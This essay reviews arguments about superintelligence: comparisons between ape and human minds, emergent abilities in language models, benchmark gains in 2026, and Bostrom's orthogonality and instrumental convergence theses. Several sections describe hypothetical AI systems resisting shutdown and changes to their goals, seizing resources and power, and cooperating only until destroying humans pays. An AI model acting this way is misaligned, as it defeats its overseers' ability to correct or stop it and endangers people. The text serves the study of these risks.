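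In *Darwin's Mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that humans are biologically continuous with other animals but argue that our minds differ in kind. According to them, many animals can perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. Understanding that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot, for example, requires noticing that two pairs of very different things share a relation. They also argue that this ability underlies analogy, abstract rules, causal theories and our understanding of other people's minds. They surveyed the animal experiments on each of these and found none whose results required the ability.

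In a common test of relational reasoning, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose between another identical pair and a mismatched one. None of the shapes reappear, so the animal can't choose by matching individual shapes. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, trained two hooded crows to match single features such as colour and shape. The crows then scored well above chance on the relational test without any training on it. Penn and colleagues had already argued that an animal can pass such tests without reasoning about relations, by perceiving how much variety a picture contains, which is none in an identical pair and some in a mismatched one. They may be right, so the standard test can't settle whether an animal has the ability.

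A more ambitious reply explains the human abilities by greater capacity alone. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity*, argue that our ancestors gained a general increase in how much information they could take in, hold and combine, and that abilities such as language and relational reasoning followed. Seeing that glove is to hand as sock is to foot, for example, requires holding four things and two relations in mind at once, which might be impossible for an animal with slightly less capacity. If they are right, the difference between ape and human is one of degree by the strict definition, because more memory and processing would in principle have been enough. This would count against Bostrom's claim about special architecture. But it wouldn't make it any easier to predict what a larger mind would be like, because nobody studying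 apes could have worked out what a few more items in memory would lead to.

### What people learned from one another

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that most people misunderstand how humans differ from chimpanzees. He accepts that human brains are about three times larger and that humans do better on many mental tests. But he thinks individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in being able to learn language, learn a great deal from others, and cooperate closely within their groups. He also says that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, although other researchers found that this advantage largely disappears when humans get as much practice at the test.

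These traits led to symbolic knowledge and to technology that improves from one generation to the next, both of which Vinding calls "zero-to-one" differences. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas we can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence might improve those predictions, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some. That step came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had much the same potential as we do but no science, which took thousands of years of accumulated culture to develop.

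The Neanderthal estimates fit this history well, as does the finding that toddlers matched chimpanzees on physical tasks. If Vinding is right, people who compare a modern physicist with a chimpanzee credit a single brain with the work of thousands of generations, and so will expect too much from a single brilliant machine. Bostrom partly agrees with this account, writing that spoken language, and perhaps writing and printing, hugely increased what people could do together.

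Yet a machine wouldn't need to start where early humans did. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that artificial minds are easy to copy, so each copy could begin with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a human child needs twenty years to catch up. If learning from others is what made us powerful, minds that can pass on what they learn in an afternoon might go through something like our cultural history very quickly. Vinding's account therefore gives us less reason to worry about a lone genius and more reason to worry about a large population of machines that communicate.

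The zero-to-one argument also has a gap. Nobody can discover physics from nothing twice, but there may be other things we lack entirely, and we may be unable to name them. Darwin imagined apes saying that they lacked language, though real apes would need language to say so. Vinding replies with the economist Robin Hanson's point that goldfish fail to understand us because they have no abstract thought at all. Humans have abstract thought, along with whole sciences of minds. Vinding also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who says he could calculate how much computing a star-sized computer could do and how long its signals would take to reach another star.

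Such calculations set limits on what a mind could do but don't predict its behaviour. Similarly, anyone can look up how many letters would fit on a neighbour's laptop without learning what he has written. We may be able to use physics and economics to estimate how fast a superintelligence could grow, but to know whether it would mind our being here, we would need to know what it wanted.

Vinding also disputes the idea that a village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side on a scale of ability, with AI far above both. He points to chess ratings, where a complete beginner has about 300 points and the best human ever reached 2,882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. If so, the gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and perfection. Chess is a small, closed game with a ceiling, as Vinding acknowledges, and nobody knows whether science or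 politics has one. But the ratings are a good reason not to assume that human ability occupies a tiny part of every scale.

MIRI was more optimistic, arguing that if the random mixing of two parents' genes can produce Einstein, deliberate engineering should be able to achieve much more. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a reason for doubt. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing the tank would make a crawling rocket car very fast in an afternoon, but someone whose home-made car has just reached walking pace may still be centuries from building a rocket. Similarly, people may differ from one another mostly in how many harmful mutations they carry. Einstein would then be an unusually undamaged example of the common human design, and we could learn little from him about how easy that design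 is to improve.

### Two apes with similar brains

Bostrom compares our future with superintelligent AI to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. We can't infer from this argument about power what the more powerful mind would choose to do, and people have made very different choices about animals. Chimpanzees and bonobos are a better test of whether a mind's size predicts its conduct, because they are each other's closest relatives and have brains of similar size.

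Chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours. In *Lethal Aggression in Pan*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities, some going back five decades. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including inferred and suspected cases, and one suspected killing by bonobos. The chimpanzee killings average more than eight per community.

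Bonobos can also be generous to strangers. Tan and Hare (2013), in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, put a bonobo in a room with food and let it open a door to either a stranger or a member of its own group. Most let the stranger in and gave up some of their food. They did so only when they could interact with the stranger, so they probably shared partly for the company.

*Differences in Expression of Male Aggression Between Wild Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) challenged the reputation for peacefulness that findings like these had given bonobos. The researchers followed individual males from three bonobo communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities in Tanzania, and recorded every aggressive act from a chase to a bite. Male bonobos were aggressive towards other males 2.8 times as often as male chimpanzees were, and three times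 as often when counting only physical contact. But male chimpanzees ganged up on a victim much more often, and were more aggressive towards females. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more.

One possible explanation is that a male chimpanzee depends on other males as allies against neighbouring groups, so picking fights with them is risky, and an attack by several males at once can kill. A male bonobo fights alone and risks less. So neither species is simply more aggressive. How an animal behaves depends on who the other animal is and what it risks by fighting, neither of which can be inferred from brain size.

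The motives of chimpanzees and bonobos differ only in degree. Both apes can be aggressive and both can be tolerant, but they differ in how much of each they show and to whom. A difference of that sort still decides whether a rival at the edge of the territory lives. Humans are equally related to both species, and someone who knew only these two apes would have had no good reason to prefer either as a model for predicting how a primate with three times as many neurons would treat strangers.

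### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers can't breed a series of primates that differ only in size, but they can do roughly that with language models by training one design at several sizes on similar text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which larger models seemed to gain an ability suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On other tasks, too, scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose steeply.

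Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are an effect of how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens (fragments of text) long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵⁰. This is 0.5 per cent when *p* is 0.90, 7.7 per cent when it is 0.95 and 60.5 per cent when it is 0.99. A plot of fully correct answers would therefore stay near zero and then leap, although the model's accuracy on each token had risen only from 90 to 99 per cent.

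A short test exaggerates how suddenly an ability appears. A model that answers 0.5 per cent of questions correctly has about a 60 per cent chance of getting none right on a test of 100, so researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability when it only rarely succeeds. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, the scores of models in the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size, and a longer test showed that the smaller models were better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. In image-recognition networks, they produced apparent jumps just by scoring more strictly.

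Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. The jump in the score still matters even if the underlying progress is smooth, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. But Schaeffer and colleagues undermine the inference that such a jump reflects a new kind of mind.

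Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and compared them by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tests of knowledge and arithmetic, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the models' predictions reached a certain quality, then began to rise, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A small model trained for longer could reach the same threshold as a large one. So where there was a threshold, it depended on how much the model had learned, and greater size was one way to reach it.

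In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a different source of jumps in ability. They trained many small networks on short examples of tasks such as addition, then tested them on longer ones. Networks of the same size differed only in the random choices made at the start of training, yet some learned a method that worked for longer sums and others failed almost completely, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded changed gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained only one network at each size might therefore see a sudden leap or a nearly straight line, depending on luck.

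The difference between these networks is closer to a difference in kind than anything in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. A network that has missed the general method won't find it by running faster or for longer, even though another network of the same size has learned it. But retraining might supply the method, much as Deutsch supposes that the right changes to an ape's neurons would supply what the ape lacks. The result also bears on Herculano-Houzel's threshold, since larger brains may likewise have made language more likely without making it certain at any particular size. Biologists can't test this by repeating primate evolution, and they have only one surviving human lineage to study.

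Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that researchers should call a model's new ability emergent only if they can show that the model has acquired a simpler internal organisation that accounts for it. In their view, a surprising rise in scores is not enough. This standard is demanding but appropriate, because a higher score could come from a new method or from more reliable use of an old one.

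### A leap and a steady line in 2026

The largest recent leap came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games created by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players have to work out the rules as they go, and people can solve every game. The revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50 per cent as the best score by a leading model at the test's release in March. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported 62.7 per cent for that model, tested with the standard software that the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparison.

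A broader measure changed less dramatically over the same months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Its update with data to September 2026 gives a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a similar rate of increase.

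The two records are compatible. Epoch AI's method assumes that a model's score on any one test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability grows. The curve is flat while the test is far too hard, steep when the model's ability is near the test's difficulty, and flat again near the top. On the usual form of that curve, a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent takes the same gain in ability as a rise from 37.3 to 99.5 per cent, though most people would find the second rise less startling. Steady improvement can therefore look like the arrival of a new ability to anyone watching a single hard test. But the steadiness is partly a matter of convention, because intelligence has no natural unit and a line that is straight on one scale would be curved on another.

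Neither record isolates the effect of size. Developers also changed how they trained their models between March and September, and the software around a model can make a large difference. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, the foundation also ran it with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task, and it scored 99.9 per cent. The model was the same size in both runs, so much of what had looked like a missing ability seems to have been difficulty keeping track of information.

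## The paperclip maximiser and the claim that motives do not follow from intelligence

A test score measures how well a machine can pursue the goal the test sets, but not what it would pursue if left to itself. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom separated ability from motive with a deliberately silly example. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change this goal and turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It could do this without hating anyone. In a later paper, Bostrom wrote that humans might be a threat to such a machine and would certainly be a physical resource.

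### Two theses

That paper, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), states the general claim behind the example, called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so in principle almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means. By intelligence Bostrom means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

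The standard model of rational choice shows why the two might come apart. An agent assigns a utility *U*(*o*) to each possible outcome *o*, and estimates the probability *P*(*o* | *a*) of that outcome if it takes action *a*. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Greater intelligence gives the agent more accurate probabilities and more actions to choose from, but nothing in the formula alters *U*. A paperclip maximiser could predict human grief perfectly and still choose its actions only by how many paperclips it expects them to produce.

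Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only intelligence, not a richer sense of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also notes that a combination of intelligence and motives can be logically possible without being easy to build.

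To predict what a superintelligence would do, Bostrom needs a second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine can't make paperclips after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own existence.

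Bostrom argues that even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition, because the machine could always use more resources to check its work. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it has made a mistake, and each round of checking and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If checking carries no penalty, another round is always worthwhile. But if the goal included a penalty of 0.01 percentage points per round, the machine would stop after two. Bostrom allows for this by assuming that checking has no relevant drawback and that the machine has nothing better to do. His conclusion therefore depends on details of the goal, though someone would have to think of including the penalty.

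He sets other limits on the thesis too. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that lacks technology that makes expansion easy, or that faces equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worth the resources it would take. Where the thesis applies, it predicts what an agent would try to obtain but not how, since a superintelligence might think of methods no human would.

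### Human minds as a small cluster

Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in design, so they are close together in the space of all possible minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, develops this idea in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that humans form a natural class because we share a brain architecture, whereas "AI" is a catch-all, like a word for everything that isn't a duck. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share some very old cellular machinery.

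Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why the alien would find her attractive. He treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the observer's mind. Someone who assumes that a superintelligence would resent or pity us may be making the same mistake.

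Human emotions are a product of evolution. Bostrom says it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien had motives concerning food, injury or offspring, because it too would have evolved. If its species were social, it might also resent free-riders. But an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

The large number of possible minds is a good reason not to infer human emotions from intelligence alone, but it isn't evidence that a particular machine would lack them, because we can't infer from it which minds people will build. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are readable because writers don't choose letters at random. Similarly, developers train language models on human writing, so they aren't choosing minds at random.

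### What curiosity does

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind could be intelligent without being curious, which many people find hard to believe. They agree that any effective agent must investigate what it doesn't understand. Animals do this because they feel curious, and humans also enjoy their curiosity and admire it in others. But a different mind could decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information would be.

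Suppose a paperclip maximiser can mine only one of two hills. The first will certainly yield enough metal for 60 million paperclips. The second has an even chance of yielding enough for 100 million, and otherwise yields nothing. Without more information the machine should choose the first hill, since the second would yield only enough for 50 million on average. If it surveys the second hill before choosing, it will get 100 million half the time and fall back on 60 million the other half, for an average of 80 million. The survey is therefore worth 20 million paperclips, but only because its result can change which hill the machine mines. Decision theorists call this amount the *value of information*, and the machine should carry out the survey if doing so would reduce its output by less than that.

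Curiosity seems to have an advantage when nobody can estimate the benefit of investigating in advance, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could manage without it. A person might dig up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. A machine could learn how often such digging had turned up something valuable and adopt a policy of investigating odd patches when doing so takes little effort. It might even choose what to investigate better than we do, because human curiosity evolved long before science. For example, many people enjoy the story that Thor throws lightning bolts but are bored by the far more useful physics of lightning.

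They also argue that we could not persuade such a machine to adopt curiosity by telling it how pleasant curiosity is. A machine that wanted only to make titanium cubes could correctly predict that it would be happy after the change and would not want to change back. But it would refuse, because it would also predict that it would make fewer cubes. They compare the offer to a pill that would make a person feel delighted every time she opened a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but few of us would want to enjoy it for its own sake.

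None of this means that the machine would be coldly logical. In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping wings. They allow that a machine might have strange passions, and that one rewarded early on for exploring might develop something like an instinct to explore.

The curiosity example shows that a mind can perform the function of a feeling without having the feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a superintelligence would most likely do this by pure calculation, because that is the most efficient way. This is less certain, because calculating the value of every possible inquiry takes time and computing power, and a rough general tendency to explore might take less. They concede that language models may have come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans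 did, though they would expect a machine able to redesign itself to replace an inefficient drive.

### Could a superintelligence question its own goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for human extinction from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about *general intelligence*, the broad kind that humans have, while the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

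Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of intelligence throughout doesn't help. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like a Go program, which plays superbly but knows nothing outside the board, and so poses no such threat. To become dangerous, the program would have to think beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise these things could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

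Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers by considering four possibilities that Müller and Cannon themselves list:

- **The machine cannot reflect on its goals.** Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that we can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** He regards this as an open question that may depend on the design.
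- **It reflects but doesn't revise its goals.** This is what he expects in nearly all cases.
- **It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

His reason for the third answer is that comparing goals requires a standard. When a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it can judge the change only by the number of paperclips that would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. But suppose a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser converted to ecosystem preservation, and offered it a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

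Häggström adds that a superintelligent Go player could think every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but might judge some of them false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing all humans has no negative utility so long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means something else, such as more suffering, the machine could agree that killing all humans has negative utility and still not care.

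This is a good answer to the charge that the machine would have to be brilliant yet unable to think about its goals. But the answer assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a machine couldn't rise above paperclips, Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending.

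Bostrom had stated the condition in 2003, when he limited his argument for stable goals to systems with a clearly identified top goal. He thought that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might not have one, which would explain why people revise their goals. A woman who gives up a career to look after her father may be using one of her values to judge another. A machine with several conflicting motives could do the same, though the result would depend on those motives. Researchers have to measure whether real systems pursue consistent goals at all.

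### Emotion and common sense

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) rejects the idea that a goal can simply be added to a bare intelligence. She cites research on *embodied cognition*, the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain, and that even abstract concepts have roots in perception, movement and emotion. Human intelligence appears to be a strongly integrated system that includes desires, a sense of self and common sense, and Mitchell finds no evidence in psychology or neuroscience that pure rationality could exist apart from the rest.

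Mitchell criticises an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent climate-control system is told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to eliminate the human population. She thinks Russell imagines a machine with superhuman intelligence but without basic common sense.

The example works even if the machine has common sense. It could know that its makers would be horrified and still go ahead, just as a tax lawyer can know what Parliament intended by a law and still look for a way around it. This knowledge improves *P* in the formula, but it affects the machine's choice only if *U* gives weight to what the makers wanted.

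Mitchell's wider point is harder to answer. Nearly all her evidence comes from humans, so it can't show that every intelligent system must combine the same ingredients. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the chess program Stockfish, which beats the best human players without being happy or sad. But chess is a narrow domain, and Mitchell is talking about general intelligence. Since 2021, language models have acquired a good deal of everyday knowledge without bodies, which weakens the strongest versions of her view. They learned it from human writing, though, so they don't show that a machine could learn common sense without also learning something about how people feel.

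### Whether better reasoners would agree about morality

If some goals really are better than others, we might expect a better reasoner to find out which. The philosopher Tim Mulgan connects this hope with the dispute between Hume and Kant in *What might superintelligences value?* (2015). Hume's followers think that learning about the world should not change a person's desires, while Kant's followers expect the desires of rational beings to converge.

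A reader of the essay complained that this was unfair to Hume, since someone who wants gin will stop wanting to drink from a glass on learning that it contains petrol. Hume's view still holds if we separate instrumental goals from final ones. The discovery removes the desire to drink from this glass but not the desire for gin.

Häggström points out that moral convergence requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave the first claim a 60 per cent chance, and each later claim a 60 per cent chance if the earlier ones held, would give the combination only about 22 per cent.

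Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might plan superbly but lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires. This defence makes the thesis more modest, since it allows that most superintelligences might have that faculty and be moral.

Even if convergence happened, it might not be good for people. Mulgan suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and abandon their earlier desires in order to serve it. Humans might be irrelevant to that purpose. If the correct morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested a compromise that would give almost the whole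 accessible universe to this project and keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best ethical outcome, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

Mulgan adds that our attempts to make a machine friendly could backfire. He thinks a superintelligence could reliably benefit us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have experiences and goals. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge. Even a machine carefully designed to care about us might then reluctantly conclude that we do not matter. But a machine might not need this sort of understanding to be reliably helpful, since an accurate model of what people want might be enough.

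There are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and a single correct morality. Stuart Armstrong, who has written in defence of the thesis, pointed out to Häggström that we can picture a machine's goals moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects. They could settle almost anywhere if the thesis holds, or always in the same place if there is one compelling morality. There might instead be a moderate number of places where they could settle, in which case designers would need to start the machine near a good one.

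### A machine with no wish to dominate

Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accept that intelligence doesn't bring human motives with it, but they find this reassuring. They argue that the wish to dominate others comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine without evolved drives would not have it. In their view, people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human psychology onto machines. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence need not want freedom or power. He sees nothing implausible in one with no desire to revolt, whose highest goal is to serve humanity.

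The reply, based on instrumental convergence, is that a machine could have a reason to take control without any wish to dominate, just as people fill in their tax returns without a drive to do so. Bostrom uses this comparison to explain why he avoids the phrase "AI drives", which suggests an inner urge that the machine might not feel. A paperclip maximiser would take control of a power station, without any rivalry or pride, if doing so would lead to more paperclips than leaving it alone.

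Pinker and LeCun have therefore ruled out one motive for seizing power, but a machine could still seize it for another reason. Bostrom has identified a reason to acquire power, but has not shown that it would usually be decisive. A machine whose only goal was to translate a letter by noon would have little reason to take over a power station. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions apply to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, easy ways to gather resources and a goal that more resources would always serve.

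He also warns against being reassured by good behaviour that is only instrumental. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they maintain its computers. If it came to expect that destroying us would let it calculate more digits, its behaviour would change at once without any change in its goal.

### From possible minds to probable ones

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly superintelligence. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice, so that a friendly superintelligence would be extraordinarily lucky. The post argues that Bostrom and Armstrong defend only the weakest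 claim, though their language sometimes suggests a stronger one.

The word "orthogonal" invites this confusion because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll on what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals, 14 of 16 people answered that there was none or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, but the polls show how easily people read the claim in different ways.

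In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Armstrong summarises his argument that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence we could create. If he is right, builders would have a wide choice of goals, but we would still need to know which goals they would choose and how often they would fail to produce an AI that has them.

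Intelligence and human-friendly goals might go together in practice for several reasons. The forum post mentions two: most developers want AI with motives compatible with ours, and it may be very hard to model social behaviour without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there are too many ways for an AI to perform well in training, and that too few of them would lead to a good future. This is a real worry, but to judge how probable a good future is, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each of these ways, as well as how many there are.

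Uncertainty about that does not justify confidence that all will be well. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) criticises people who reason that because we don't understand some feature of future machines, we need not worry about it. Häggström puts the risk of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence within the next hundred years at around 10 per cent. He calls this a subjective probability and bases it on a book-length argument, since nobody could derive it from the orthogonality thesis alone.

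In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives even if the thesis is true. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And if we know neither its goal nor its origin, we may still be able to predict some of its instrumental goals.

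Language models don't fit neatly into any of these. Developers influence the models' goals only indirectly, and the models learn from the writing of many people without copying any one person's brain. It is also harder to predict a system's conduct from instrumental reasoning when the system has no stable final goal. A forecast about a superintelligence built from such models would have to begin with what training has put into them.

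## Forecasts from how humans treat animals, and the objection that they are speculation

Many people start their forecasts from how humans treat animals, the one case we know of in which a more intelligent creature has power over less intelligent ones. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever gained control, we would survive only as long as they allowed it, and that if we were lucky "they might decide to keep us as pets".

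Others who use the comparison expect worse. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, wrote that people farm pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. He suggested that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent a superintelligence may be towards humans. It might destroy a city with no more hesitation than people would feel about destroying an anthill to build a motorway.

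Minsky's remark is mostly about power. A pet eats, breeds and goes outdoors when its owner allows it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that anyone who lives at another's mercy is unfree, even if the other is kind. But the remark gives no reason to expect kindness. People keep pets largely for company, which we want because we are social animals, and a machine might not need it. Eden makes the bolder claim that indifference grows with the gap, and we can check this at least roughly against how people treat animals.

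### Dogs, pigs and lobsters

The gap in intelligence between humans and an animal does not determine how people treat it. Many people who let a dog sleep on the bed also eat pigs that spent their lives in cages, though nobody has shown that pigs are much less intelligent than dogs. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists both among the animals that clearly show signs of sentience, the capacity to have experiences.

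People treat dogs and pigs differently because they want a dog's company and a pig's meat. Hunters wanted the sea mink's fur, and would have left sea minks alone if they had been completely indifferent to them. Pigs and sea minks suffered because people wanted something from them, had the power to take it, and cared too little about them to stop. A large advantage in intelligence may give a machine that power over us, but it doesn't make the machine want anything from us or care less about us. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals at least gives a reason why a machine might want our resources. The treatment of pigs and minks illustrates what could happen then, but it is little evidence that it would happen.

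Other people find hope in the spread of concern for animals. According to Van Belle's literature review, debate about which animals are sentient was at first mainly about mammals, then extended to other vertebrates, and has now reached some invertebrates. The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers octopuses and lobsters. Van Belle also cites research in which the public, people who work with animals, and policymakers generally favoured reducing the suffering of sentient animals, although they would protect animals far less than they protect people.

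Over the same decades, the number of animals that people farm and kill each year has grown. Legal recognition does not necessarily prevent this. The 2022 Act created a committee to report on how government policy affects animals' welfare, but it did not ban eating lobster. Growth in the number of animals can also outweigh real improvements in their treatment. Suppose a reform halves the suffering of each hen on a farm, but rising demand increases the flock from 1,000 hens to 3,000. Total suffering still rises by half.

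Human brains have hardly changed since people began to pass animal welfare laws, so trends since then don't show the effect of greater intelligence. This applies both to the growing concern for animals that optimists extrapolate and to the growing number farmed, which pessimists emphasize. People's knowledge, wealth and farming methods have changed, and these changes taught them more about what animals feel while making it cheaper to raise animals in huge numbers. We can infer that a better understanding of other creatures' suffering doesn't guarantee less of it, but we can't infer what a more intelligent species would have done with the same knowledge.

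### Why we don't trade with ants

People often respond to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with us instead of harming us by saying that we don't trade with ants. They usually assume that ants are too weak to have anything we want, or that we could simply take it. Grace (2023) thinks this is wrong. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about three dollars in sugar. She guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for five dollars a day, less than a human cleaner would charge. Ants could also clear pipes, find leaks inside walls, or leave our kitchens without being poisoned.

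We can't take most of these services by force, and we can't buy them because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell an ant what the job is or what it would be paid, and it may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. AI systems can already talk to us. Grace considers the objection that a superintelligence might find our concepts as limited as we find an ant's, but she points out that even a bargain as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be worth a great deal to an ant.

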